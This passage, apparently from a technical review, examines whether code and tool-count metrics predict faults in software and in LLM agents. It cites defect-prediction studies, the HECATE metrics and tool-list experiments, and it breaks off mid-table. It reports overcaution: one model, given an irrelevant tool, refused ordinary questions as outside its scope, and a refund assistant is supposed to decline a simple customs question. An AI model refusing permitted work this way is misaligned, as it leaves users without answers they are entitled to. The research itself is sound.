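A new project has no history, so it would be convenient to borrow a predictor from an old one. Nagappan, Ball and Zeller (2006), in *Mining Metrics to Predict Component Failures*, tested this on five Microsoft products, among them the graphics library DirectX and part of Internet Explorer. For each module, they counted the faults behind problems that customers reported in the first six months after release. The table gives the rank correlations of four metrics with those faults. (The paper does not disclose which product is which.)

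| Metric for a module | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total executable lines | 0.13 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Number of classes | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.44 |
| Lines in the longest function | −0.24 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

At least one metric predicted defects in each of the five products, but no single metric did so in all of them. Total complexity and total lines rose and fell together from product to product, as expected from the previous section.

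Product D's team already used similar metrics to find and rewrite overly complex code, and the product's faults were spread more evenly across modules. A metric may stop predicting faults once developers act on it, so a weak correlation in such a team is poor evidence that the metric was worthless.

The team then combined the metrics into one model for each product. For product E, the model explained 92% of the variation in faults when fitted to all the modules. In five other trials, the team fitted it to two thirds of the modules and forecast the faults in the rest. Despite the close fit to all the modules, the correlation between forecast and actual faults ranged from −0.82 to 0.98, partly because there were so few modules.

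Models worked even less well when moved from one product to another. Only two of the 20 possible transfers gave a significant correlation on both measures used. Nagappan and colleagues advise against using complexity metrics on a project without first validating them there.

Zimmermann and colleagues (2009) ran a much larger test with 622 pairings of projects. According to *Bellwethers* (Krishna and Menzies, 2017), a predictor trained on the first project worked on the second in only 4% of them. The standard was demanding, since precision, recall and accuracy all had to exceed 0.75. But even when two projects came from the same domain, a predictor trained on one often failed on the other, and transfer could work in one direction only. In Microsoft's presentation of the results, a predictor trained on Firefox worked on Internet Explorer, but not the reverse.

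Researchers responded with more elaborate methods for adapting a model to a new project, but these brought less progress than their number suggests. Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski replicated 24 methods published between 2008 and 2015 in *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*. The best was a fairly simple one from 2009 that standardises the data.

Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey*, compared published cross-project models with two that rank a project's modules by size alone, one from largest to smallest and the other from smallest to largest. Neither ranking needs training data. Using the same data sets and scores as the original papers, they found that the size rankings matched or beat most of the existing cross-project models, including many new ones. They recommend both rankings as baselines for future work.

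This shows only that most of the alternatives were no better than size, not that size is a good predictor. Having two opposite baselines also gives researchers some freedom, because, as in the invented example above, one does well when the score counts files and the other when it counts lines. For a fair comparison, they have to choose a baseline before seeing the results. Still, it is striking that so many sophisticated models failed to beat a sorted list. Herbold (2018), in *Benchmarking cross-project defect prediction approaches with costs metrics*, tested 26 methods by cost and found that treating everything as faulty was better on average.

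Krishna and Menzies are more optimistic. They looked for a "bellwether", the one project in a group whose data best predicts all the others. In a group of Apache projects, a predictor built on the bellwether did at least as well as one built on each project's own earlier version. The same approach failed to predict how long developers would take to close reported issues. It also requires several projects with known outcomes, so it cannot help the first team in a new field. The subject remains open, and *Interpretable Software Defect Prediction from Project Effort and Static Code Metrics* (2024) again set out to assess both the effects of size and complexity and the reliability of cross-project prediction.

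### The case for cheap metrics

Code metrics do have one large advantage, which is that a tool can compute them on the first day of a project. They also don't have to be very accurate to be useful. If a team can inspect only a fifth of its modules and would otherwise choose at random, a mediocre ranking is an improvement. Nagappan and colleagues cite a study of telephone switches by Ohlsson and Alberg in which the 20% of modules that design metrics marked as riskiest accounted for 47% of the failures. (Those modules were probably larger than average, so the gain per line was likely smaller than it looks.)

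In the best-known defence of static code attributes (metrics that a tool can compute without running the program), Menzies and colleagues (2007) found them very effective. The disagreement with later work may come partly from how methods were scored. Rahman and Devanbu agreed with Menzies and colleagues that naive Bayes, a simple statistical method, worked best for code metrics when judged by AUROC. But when they counted faults found per line, it did worse than every other method they tried. Both sides could therefore be right, depending on whether a team mainly wants to read less code or avoid missing a faulty file.

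### From faults in code to failing agents

Forecasting faults, even accurately, is different from forecasting failures. A fault is a mistake in the code, and a failure is something that goes visibly wrong when the program runs. Nagappan and colleagues cite Adams's finding that, in eight large systems, only 2% of faults would on average cause a failure within 50 years of use. They also cite Fenton and Neil's *A Critique of Software Defect Prediction Models* (1999) for the conclusion that the number of faults per line cannot measure reliability. A module with twenty faults in code that rarely runs may be more reliable than one with a single fault on a path every user takes.

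Structural metrics for agents have the same problem. The refund assistant's prompt might contain a badly written instruction for parcels sent to military addresses. A count of decision points would include that instruction, but the number of runs that fail because of it depends on how many customers have such addresses. A count made before deployment cannot capture that, so a study of agents should measure failed runs and exposure directly instead of counting weak spots in the design.

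A complexity score for agents should also have to beat simple baselines. For the refund assistant, these might be last month's failure rate for each type of request and the length of the customer's message. If a formula combining tools, permissions and branches forecasts failures no better than these, there is little reason to calculate it. The test should also use agents that were not used to fit the formula. The Microsoft results also give reason to distrust universal limits, such as a rule that no agent should have more than ten tools. A limit that works for the refund assistant might be far too strict for a coding agent, or too lenient for one that handles medical records.

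Failure history should be easier to collect for agents than it was for the telephone switch, which took two years to produce 1,500 fault reports. A busy assistant could have that many failed runs in a week. But an agent's history may go out of date sooner, because replacing the underlying model can change its behaviour everywhere, even if its tools, permissions and code stay the same. Structural metrics would then be most useful just after such a replacement or before the first deployment, when there are few relevant runs to learn from.

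## Complexity metrics applied to the source code of agents

Xu and colleagues applied El Emam's test, which holds code size fixed, to their 52 metrics for agent code. Their tool, HECATE, analyses source code without running it or calling a model. It measures each component's code, prompts and tool definitions together. A component is usually a class that binds a prompt to some tools.

Eleven of the 52 metrics are old, including cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's measures and four of the six Chidamber-Kemerer metrics. The other 41 are new, and many of them come from Rombaut's comparison of coding agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding agents, points out that Rombaut's comparison does not cover permissions beyond the isolation of running code. HECATE has no permission count either, and it cannot count steps because they exist only once an agent runs. Of the refund assistant's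 four counts, the HECATE study therefore tests only tools and decision points.

### Decision points in a prompt

Code has a control flow graph in which a program can count forks, but a prompt is free text. HECATE therefore treats a prompt as a list of instructions, some of which apply only under a condition. Suppose the refund assistant's prompt reads:

> Be polite. Always quote the refund policy. If tracking shows no delivery, offer a refund. If the parcel has arrived and the customer disputes it, ask for a photo.

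Two of the four instructions are conditional, so the share of conditional instructions is 0.5. The last one is also a compound condition, because it joins two requirements with "and". HECATE finds conditions by looking for words such as "if", "when" and "unless". It would probably miss "Refunds over $100 need approval", although that sentence makes the agent's behaviour branch just as an "if" would.

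Xu and colleagues illustrate their metrics with RoleZero, the MetaGPT component mentioned earlier, which has 439 lines and has had 27 repeat bug fixes.

| Metric | What HECATE found in RoleZero | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Memory attributes | Data fields named context, memory, state_machine and cmd_prompt_current_state | 4 |
| Model call sites | Places in the code that call the model | 12 |
| Runtime attributes | Distinct data fields used outside the set-up code | 45 |
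| Injection surface | 7 placeholders and 5 other spots where code inserts values into prompts | 12 |
| Prompt templates | Separate prompt texts | 15 |
| Share of conditional instructions | 7 of 26 instructions | 0.27 |
| Compound conditions | Instructions that combine several conditions | 6 |
| Logic balance | 7 conditional instructions against 57 branches in the code | 7/64 = 0.11 |

Some of these numbers are easy to misread. RoleZero calls the model from 12 places in its code, but one of those calls could sit inside a loop and run a hundred times, so the count is a poor measure of a run's length. HECATE counts memory attributes by looking for fields whose names contain words such as "memory", "state", "history" or "log", so renaming "history" to "messages" would lower the count without changing what the agent does.

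### Ten survivors out of 52

The main sample has 118 components from 18 open-source repositories. Each component has at least 50 lines, and the median length is 200. Xu and colleagues extracted three outcomes from each component's version history: the number of its elements that developers had fixed at least twice, the number of calendar months in which someone had changed it, and the number of people who had changed it. They calculated partial rank correlations, controlling for the logarithm of lines of code. With 118 components, a correlation is significant if its absolute value is at least about 0.18.

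| Metric | Repeated fixes | Active months | Authors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory attributes | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Model call sites | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Runtime attributes | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Response for a class | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Share of conditional instructions | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Halstead volume | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
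| Cyclomatic complexity | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Tool definitions | −0.05 | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Tool-dispatch branches | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

(Tool-dispatch branches are "if" statements that choose what to do based on the name of a tool.)

Ten metrics passed on all three outcomes. Seven are new (all those in the RoleZero table except logic balance), and the other three are response for a class and two Halstead counts. The average correlation for cyclomatic complexity fell from 0.39 to 0.06 when the researchers controlled for size, much as studies of ordinary programs would suggest. The correlation for model call sites stayed at 0.38.

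Luck is unlikely to explain why all ten metrics passed on all three outcomes. The outcomes overlap, since a component that people change in many months tends to have more authors and more fixes, so a metric that passes on one is more likely to pass on the others. But even if the outcomes were identical, we would expect only two or three of 52 metrics unrelated to them to pass at the 5% level.

The averages make some of the old metrics look worse than they are. Repeated fixes are the outcome closest to faults, and on that outcome cyclomatic complexity scored 0.19, just above the threshold. Halstead's "effort" measure scored 0.35, nearly as high as model call sites. These metrics failed because they had little or no relation to the number of months and authors. A reader interested mainly in bugs might reasonably give the first column more weight than the last.

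The prompt results are the most novel part of the study. The share of conditional instructions in a prompt is a proportion, while cyclomatic complexity is a total, so the fair comparison in code is the number of branches per line. Branches per line scored only 0.06, against 0.27 for the share of conditional instructions. The three prompt metrics that survived stayed between 0.21 and 0.29 when the researchers controlled for runtime attributes as well as code size, so they don't seem to be indirect measures of code complexity. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the results either. A Halstead-style volume of the prompt, which correlates 0.97 with its word count, scored just 0.07.

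However, the result for conditional instructions depends somewhat on the minimum component size. When Xu and colleagues varied this minimum from 0 to 150 lines, the average correlation ranged from 0.06 to 0.31 and was stronger when they left out small components. The correlation for memory attributes stayed between 0.35 and 0.45.

### Distinct elements or volume?

Xu and colleagues explain the surviving metrics by what they call structural breadth. These metrics count how many different things a component has to manage, rather than how much text it contains. One 200-line component can have 3 memory attributes and another 30, so the number of attributes can provide information that length does not. The same reasoning would explain why response for a class, which counts the distinct methods a class can reach, did better than cyclomatic complexity.

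This idea is sensible, but it explains the successes better than the failures. The number of distinct imports also measures breadth, and it scored 0.03. The number of different models that a component names scored −0.13, and the number of different methods it uses to interpret the model's output scored −0.10. Tool definitions are distinct elements too. The share of conditional instructions was among the successes even though it is a proportion, not a count. These results give little reason to assume that a new breadth metric would work.

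Small changes in definition also matter a great deal. HECATE counts a component's data fields in two ways. The traditional count covers fields that the set-up code creates and scored −0.20, while the new count covers fields that the rest of the code uses and scored 0.33. Perhaps declaring fields at the start is a sign of tidy programming, but that explanation comes after the result. (One more metric, the variety of words in the prompts, also passed the significance test on all three outcomes, at an average of −0.22. The researchers don't include it among their ten, presumably because more variety went with less maintenance.)

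### Busy code and failing agents

None of the three outcomes is a failed run or an incident. Xu and colleagues justify them by citing Graves, Hassan and Bird, who used similar signals to predict faults. A correlation between a metric and these outcomes is therefore only indirect evidence that the metric is related to faults. The link between the outcomes and faults is also not always strong, as the mixed evidence on the number of developers showed.

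A component may also have many authors and active months because people keep extending it, not because it is faulty. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) classified the commits (saved sets of changes) in repositories of multi-agent systems. Only 27.4% corrected faults, while 40.8% were improvements, mostly to features.

Age and popularity are the most obvious confounders. A component that is three months old can't have ten active months, and a popular project attracts more contributors and bug reports than an obscure one. The repositories range from about 1,000 to 68,000 stars on GitHub, which users award to projects they like. As a project gets older and more popular, developers may also add memory fields and model calls, so the metrics and the outcomes would rise together. Holding lines of code fixed removes some of this effect, but probably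 not all.

Another problem is that the outcomes precede the measurements, because they come from the history of the code that HECATE measures. If developers fix a bug by adding a state field or a second model call to check the first, the fix raises the metric. To show that the metrics forecast maintenance, one would have to compute them on an old version and count the fixes that followed, as Graves and colleagues did.

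The 118 components are also not independent. Five repositories supply 61 of them, and components of the same project share developers, habits and age. If all the components in a repository were alike, the effective sample size would be 18, and a correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be significant, which is higher than any of the averages. The effective sample size must lie between 18 and 118, and a model that allowed for differences between repositories would give an estimate of it.

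### How much the tool result rules out

A correlation of 0.01 for tool definitions might suggest that the number of tools doesn't matter. The uncertainty is considerable, however. Using the standard approximation for a partial correlation with one control variable, the 95% interval is

```
0.01 ± 1.96 / sqrt(118 - 1 - 3)  =  roughly -0.17 to 0.19
```

Strictly, the calculation applies to a transformed correlation, but this makes almost no difference near zero. The study makes a strong effect on maintenance unlikely but does not rule out a small one, and clustering would widen the interval further.

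A bigger worry is that HECATE counts only functions labelled "@tool" in the code, which is just one way of declaring a tool. Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, needed 56 code patterns to find the tools in public servers written in seven programming languages. HECATE may therefore record few or no tools for a component that has many.

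Of the 118 components, 79 come from frameworks for building agents, where the user often supplies the tools. Another seven come from Aider, the coding agent in which Rombaut found no callable tools. If most components have a tool count at or near zero, a real effect would be hard to detect. Rombaut also shows that the number of tools can vary within one agent. SWE-agent has 3 tools by default and 35 across all its optional bundles, and Prometheus offers its model between 1 and 12 depending on the stage of the task.

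So the result is weak evidence about whether extra tools cause runs to fail. It doesn't contradict *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), where one model's average score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one tool to 62.3 in scenarios with seven. A long tool list could easily make a model perform worse without giving developers any more code to repair.

### The held-out repositories

On the 20 held-out components, which came from repositories such as CrewAI and OpenHands, four of the new metrics kept a positive correlation after controlling for size: runtime attributes (0.44), memory attributes (0.40), compound conditions (0.19) and the share of conditional instructions (0.19). The correlation fell to 0.08 for response for a class and became negative for cyclomatic complexity and the Halstead measures.

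The paper describes this result as the two strongest metrics persisting, but it names different pairs in different places. The comparison with traditional metrics lists memory attributes and model call sites as the top two, while the discussion of the held-out repositories lists runtime attributes and memory attributes. In the main study, model call sites came second and runtime attributes third, but model call sites are not among the four metrics that persisted. A reader who saw only the summary could easily conclude that model call sites had persisted.

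The researchers give a plausible reason why some metrics transferred poorly. Newer frameworks wrap calls to the model in their own functions, so a program that searches for the usual patterns misses them. This measurement failure doesn't prove that the number of model calls has stopped mattering, but it seriously limits a metric that developers are supposed to apply to new agents.

Even the successes are uncertain. With 20 components, a correlation must reach about 0.46 to be significant, so 0.44 falls just short, and its 95% interval runs from about zero to about 0.75. The held-out components are also much larger, with a median of 939 lines against 200. Two estimates were at least as high as before in such different code, which is encouraging. They are the best evidence in the study that some structural counts are more informative than size, but they need a larger test.

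### Bug reports without a denominator

Other researchers have collected bugs from agent repositories, mostly to classify them. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classifies 3,864 bugs in three coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Of these bugs, 37.6% were where the agent invokes tools and 25% where it executes commands. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,268 bugs from forums and repositories. Of those from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 57.1% were in the agent's core, and tools came second. The results may differ because the first study covers bugs reported by users of finished products, while the second mostly covers bugs reported by people trying to build an agent.

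Coding agents spend much of their time calling tools, so one would expect many bugs there even if each call were very reliable. The 37.6% therefore doesn't show that more tools mean more bugs. The researchers would need the number of calls to calculate a bug rate, and many agents with different numbers of tools to test tool count as a predictor.

Combining existing studies doesn't solve the problem. Rombaut lists at least 20 tools for Codex and 17 for Gemini CLI, while Zhang and colleagues studied 1,192 bugs in Codex and 329 in Gemini CLI. Codex has over three times as many bugs, but three extra tools almost certainly don't explain the difference. Closed reports with a bug label made up 49% of all issues in Codex's repository and 8% in Gemini CLI's. Much of the gap in bug counts probably comes from how the two teams label and close issues.

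Rombaut deliberately made no claims about how an agent's design affects its success. Published scores for coding agents come from agents that run on different models, and the model probably affects the score more than the scaffold (the code around the model) does. A fair test would keep the model and tasks the same and change one feature of the scaffold at a time.

Most of the remaining studies also stop short of testing structural counts against failures:

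- *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) looks for associations between types of fault, symptoms and causes.
- *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) does report correlations for 221 issues with fixes, but they concern the experience of the person who made the fix. It had no significant relation to the structural or process metrics of the fix.
- *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) treats large code bases as a security risk on the grounds that they are harder to review, which is reasonable but is an assumption rather than a finding.

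Tang and colleagues found that tools that do the same job can differ greatly in complexity. In 41% of pairs written in the same programming language, one tool's main function had more than 2.5 times the cyclomatic complexity of the other's. They suggest using complexity and size to estimate how much work a tool would take to review or maintain. Using their data to test whether complexity predicts failure would first require recording how often each tool fails. Such a test could be better than most, because comparing tools that do the same job removes one source of confounding.

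### Failures that leave no trace in the repository

Even a perfect analysis of repositories would miss some failures. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared 1,196 failure records from GitHub with 397 from the research literature. The GitHub records were mostly about execution, tools and infrastructure, while the literature put more emphasis on planning and reasoning. A metric validated on repositories may therefore detect tool and infrastructure failures well but miss many planning and reasoning failures. Zhang and colleagues' definition of a bug makes this more likely, because they generally did not count a model's wrong answer unless it recurred consistently.

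Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for bugs that appear only when the model responds in a certain way and the scaffold handles that response badly. They found 255 among 3,037 actively discussed issues in four projects, or 8.4%. In 108 of the 255, the agent appeared to work normally but produced a wrong result without warning. Users are less likely to notice and report such errors than crashes, so the true share could well be higher. Developers sometimes blamed the model or were slow to act on fixes users proposed. A count of repeated fixes misses any bug that is never fixed, even one that causes many runs to fail.

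In one of these cases, Codex had edited several files when its scaffold shortened the conversation to save space. The summary left out the edits, so the agent lost track of them, wrote a new plan and waited for the user. This case gives HECATE's best metric less support than it first seems to. The fault lay in how the agent kept track of its own history, but HECATE's count of calls that shorten or compress the context, the operation that went wrong here, had an average correlation of −0.14 with maintenance effort.

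## Experiments that vary the number of tools

Researchers can give a model the same task several times and change only the list of tools. Any difference in the score then comes from the list or from chance, not from the difficulty of the task. Results so far have varied widely, partly because a longer list changes several things at once.

### How a tool list reaches the model

The developer writes a name, a description and a schema for each tool. The schema lists the arguments that a call must contain and the type of each one. For the refund assistant, one entry might look like this:

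```
name:         issue_refund
description:  Pay a customer back for an order.
arguments:    order_id (text, required)
              amount (number, required)
```

The scaffold puts the entries for all the tools into the model's context (the text the model receives as input), together with the prompt and the customer's message. It sends all the entries again at every turn of the loop. The context does not include the code that pays the refund.

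Tool descriptions can add a lot of text to a model's input. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test environment with 315 tools, whose descriptions total about 30,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). A task with 11 rounds of tool calls takes 12 requests to the model, so the tool descriptions alone add up to about 360,000 input tokens.

More tools could cause failures in at least three ways. They make the input longer, so the customer's request is a smaller part of it. They may resemble each other, which makes it easier to pick the wrong one. They also give the model more wrong actions to take, some of them harmful. Suppose the shop gives its refund assistant a seventh tool:

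| Seventh tool | Longer input | Easily confused with another tool | New action that could do damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| convert_units | Yes | No | No |
| find_order | Yes | Yes, with read_order | No |
| close_account | Yes | No | Yes |

The tool count is seven in every case, although the risks are quite different.

### Longer lists for the same task

The simplest way to test the effect of a tool list's length is to add tools unrelated to the task. In *ToolDreamer*, Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took requests from a data set for training tool use, kept the tools that each request needed, and added random ones until the list had between 10 and 128. They measured how often the model called the right tool with suitable arguments. The rate stayed roughly flat for GPT-4.1 up to 128 tools, the most that the provider accepts, and for the open model Qwen3 up to 50 tools, beyond which the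 list no longer fitted into its context. Random tools seldom resemble the right one, so these results are mainly evidence that length alone did little harm within those ranges.

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied the number of distractors, their similarity to the needed tools and the length of the task. They turned worked solutions to maths problems into 12,369 small tools and used these to build 7,699 questions. For each question, they offered the needed tools along with 5, 10, 20 or 50 distractors. Each larger set of distractors includes all of the smaller ones. The distractors have five levels of similarity, from tools for a different branch of maths to tools whose descriptions share keywords with the needed ones. The tasks range from a single tool call to eight or more calls that depend on each other.

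The table shows the share of correct answers by GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model.

| Tools offered | 2 calls | 3 calls | 4 calls | 5 calls | 6 calls | 7 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only those needed | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Plus 50 from other branches | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Plus 5 very similar | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
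| Plus 50 very similar | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.40 |

Fifty extra tools make little difference in any column, but accuracy falls by more than half between two calls and seven. The last column seems to rest on only about 15 questions, so a gap of 0.07 there is a single question. (Tasks with one call, or with eight or more, appear to be rarer still.)

Distractors barely changed newer models' scores, but this is weaker evidence that the models can ignore them than the scores suggest. With five distractors from the same branch of maths, Claude 4.6's score fell from 98.4% to 97.8%, Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 99.2% to 99.0%, and GPT-5's stayed at 99.2%. However, when they had just the needed tools, GPT-5 called a tool on only about 4% of the questions and Gemini on about 5%, so they probably had few chances to choose the wrong one. Claude's result is more informative because it used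 tools on about two thirds of the questions. But it also scored 97.8% when Choi and colleagues removed the needed tools, so most of the questions didn't require them.

The tasks in ComplexMCP do require tools. Li and colleagues wrote 47 of them for simulated apps that handle things like messages, shopping, flights and shares. The hardest need more than 30 different tools and 60 calls. The team tested four models, varying the number of distractor tools from none to the full set. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 held up well, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 declined markedly once they had more than 300 tools to choose from.

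Distractors had little effect on Gemini 3 Flash, but it still completed only 55.3% of the tasks with all the tools available. This was the best result of any model, while human volunteers with the same tools and documentation completed 93.6%. The length of the tool list is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. Li and colleagues often saw models skip basic checks, for example by paying for a shopping cart without noticing that it already contained something else. GPT-5.1 tended to give up after an error and averaged only 2.6 successful calls per task, compared with about ten for the volunteers.

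Newer models cope better with many tools than older ones, which is a good reason to treat earlier reports of collapse as findings about older models. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) describes one such report, a 2025 study called RAG-MCP, in which performance clearly degraded as the number of tools grew from 1 to 11,100. The newest models in the experiments above date from early 2026, and later ones may cope better still.

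### Similar tools and interference

Choi and colleagues conclude that similar distractors make long tasks even harder, but their results support this only weakly. They took the questions that each of three models answered correctly with only the needed tools, and report the share it still answered correctly after they added distractors. As the distractors went from least to most similar, this share fell from 94.3% to 86.9% for Qwen 2.5-7B, hardly changed for GPT-4o-mini (90.0% and 89.6%), and rose from 66.1% to 73.0% for Llama 3-8B. On seven-call tasks, GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over the four list lengths was higher with the most similar distractors (about 0.37) than with the least similar (about 0.28), which is the opposite of what they conclude.

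One possible explanation is that a similar tool can either mislead the agent or work in place of the needed tool. If the needed tool solves a linear equation and a distractor does the same in a slightly different format, an agent that chooses the distractor may still get the right answer. A similarity score can't distinguish such a distractor from one that looks right but returns something else.

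The tools in this experiment are also tidier than real ones. They all have the same format, and Choi and colleagues added a suffix to distinguish tools with the same name. In practice, developers often combine tools from teams that have never coordinated. Tools that work well separately can then make an agent less effective when it has them together. Microsoft researchers, who surveyed 1,470 tool servers, call this "tool-space interference."

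For example, the shop might connect its refund assistant to a courier's server that has its own track_parcel tool. Both tracking tools work, but the courier's version covers only its own deliveries. If the model uses it to look up another company's parcel, it may find no delivery and refund an order that arrived. Testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem, and the tool count would rise by only one. A survey of servers can show how common such overlaps are, but an experiment like ToolMATH with real servers would be needed to find out how many runs they cause to fail.

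### When more tools help

*InData* (K, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) found that extra tools can also be useful when models answer questions about tables of data. The models could not write code and had to rely on a set of 100 tools, each of which does one small operation, such as averaging a column. Easy questions needed only a few tool calls, while hard ones took the better models about 16 on average. The experiment compared giving a model all 100 tools with giving it only those that appeared in a known correct solution.

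| Model | Easy, needed tools only | Easy, all 100 | Hard, needed tools only | Hard, all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92.0% | 98.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 97.3% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 90.1% | 94.5% | 70.4% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 87.6% | 93.7% | 59.2% | 58.7% |
| xLAM-3B | 56.0% | 46.1% | 4.6% | 1.9% |
| xLAM-1B | 42.8% | 11.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The four larger models mostly did better with the full set of tools, and the two small ones did worse. K and colleagues attribute the larger models' improvement to flexibility. If a call fails because a column's name is spelled differently in the file, a model with all the tools can list the columns and try again. A model with the short list can do this only if the known solution included the tool for listing columns.

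The choice of questions somewhat favours the full set. K and colleagues used only questions that gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-Next-80B had answered correctly with hints, apparently with all 100 tools available. But gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B weren't used to choose the questions, and they too did better with the full set in five of six comparisons (including medium questions). The selection therefore probably doesn't explain the whole improvement.

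This result is worse for a complexity metric than finding no effect, because a formula that adds a fixed penalty for each extra tool would correctly predict that xLAM-1B does worse with more tools but wrongly predict the same for Qwen3-Next-80B.

### One unneeded tool

The largest effect in any of these experiments came from adding a single tool. For *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 simple questions in ten subjects, such as which planet is closest to the Sun. Six models answered them first without tools and then with one tool that was from the same subject but could not help, such as one that looks up current astronomical data. The prompt did not tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it. Across the six models, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

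| Model | Correct without a tool | Correct with one unneeded tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |

Each model answered each question only once per condition, but drops this large over 500 questions can't plausibly be due to chance. The overall average of 63.5% is less meaningful because it depends on the choice of models. With the tool available, the three Gemini models averaged 49.5% and the other three averaged 77.5%.

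Adding one short tool description hardly lengthens the input, and there is no second tool to confuse it with. Llama called the useless tool on three quarters of the questions, which probably explains many of its errors. But Flash-Lite rarely called it and still lost most of its correct answers. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool list as a description of the tasks it should handle.

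Paturi and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a short instruction that told the model tools are optional and do not limit what it may answer. Flash-Lite's score rose from 23.4% to 64.4%, Llama's from 38.0% to 83.6%, and those of the two larger Gemini models to above 93%. But on questions that did need the tool, the instruction reduced how often GPT-OSS 20B called it from 94.4% to 72.4% of the time.

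Adding one tool can therefore matter more than adding a hundred. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about a third of its answers when given one unneeded tool, while dozens of extra tools helped most of the larger models in InData. The two experiments used different models and different kinds of question, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable, but a deployed agent will get both kinds of question. A customer might ask the refund assistant what a customs declaration is, and an assistant with only parcel tools might decline to answer. For models like Flash-Lite, the biggest jump in failures may come between zero tools and one, which a formula based on the number of tools would easily miss.

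### Scenarios with more tools

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) seems to give clearer support for using the number of tools to predict failure. It tested six models on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, email and calendars. As mentioned in the previous section, scores fell from 78.2 with one tool to 62.3 with seven; those scores were for Claude Opus 4.5. The same model's scores fell more with the number of turns, from 82.3 with one turn to 51.2 with seven. A turn is a group of tool calls that can run at the same time because none needs another's result. Naik and colleagues conclude that complexity reliably predicts failure, and that long sequences are a bigger problem than large tool sets.

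However, the tool counts were not assigned at random, because each scenario came with its own tools. In the example described in detail, a customer asks for all orders from the past 30 days, and the agent needs all three of its tools, which identify the customer, give today's date and list orders. If this is typical, a scenario with seven tools usually requires about seven calls, and the tool count is partly another measure of task length. The decline with more tools would then overlap with the decline with more turns, and the results don't show how much of the first would remain if the number of turns were the same.

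Subject matter could be another confounder. Claude Opus 4.5 scored around 61 on calendar scenarios and around 80 on financial ones. If calendar scenarios tend to come with more tools, some of the apparent effect of tool count would come from the difficulty of those scenarios.

The types of failure also suggest that confusion between tools was not the main problem. Between 46% and 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures were required calls that it never made, and only 14% to 15% were choices of the wrong tool. Tasks that require more calls give the agent more chances to leave one out. The scoring rule also makes them harder to pass, because the agent's calls must match the expected ones in selection, arguments and order. The score for seven tools is probably based on few scenarios, since the average scenario has only 2.7 tools.

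Tool count could still help predict failures even if extra tools don't cause them, just as lines of code predicted faults whether or not length caused them. But the number of turns had a steeper relationship with failure, and nobody has shown that adding tool count improves predictions based on turns. Adding six distractor tools to each one-tool scenario would be an easy way to test whether the tools themselves cause failures.

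### Tools installed and tools shown

An agent with hundreds of tools can use tool retrieval, in which a search program picks a shortlist of tools to show the model for each request. The program typically converts the request and each tool description into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then selects the tools whose numbers are closest to the request's. The number of tools installed and the number shown are then separate metrics, and a developer can show the model fewer tools without uninstalling any.

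The right tools can be hard to find because requests often don't resemble the tools they need. Sengupta and colleagues give the example of someone planning a barbecue, who may need a weather forecast but doesn't mention the weather. They have a model first describe the tools it would like to have, then search for real tools that match. On a large benchmark, this raised the share of needed tools among the first ten results to 54%, from about 50% with a search program trained on the requests alone.

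Missing tools hurt performance in ComplexMCP, where many tools work only after the agent has called others. For instance, the agent may have to look up the recipient's ID and lift a block before it can send a message.

| Tools shown to the model | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
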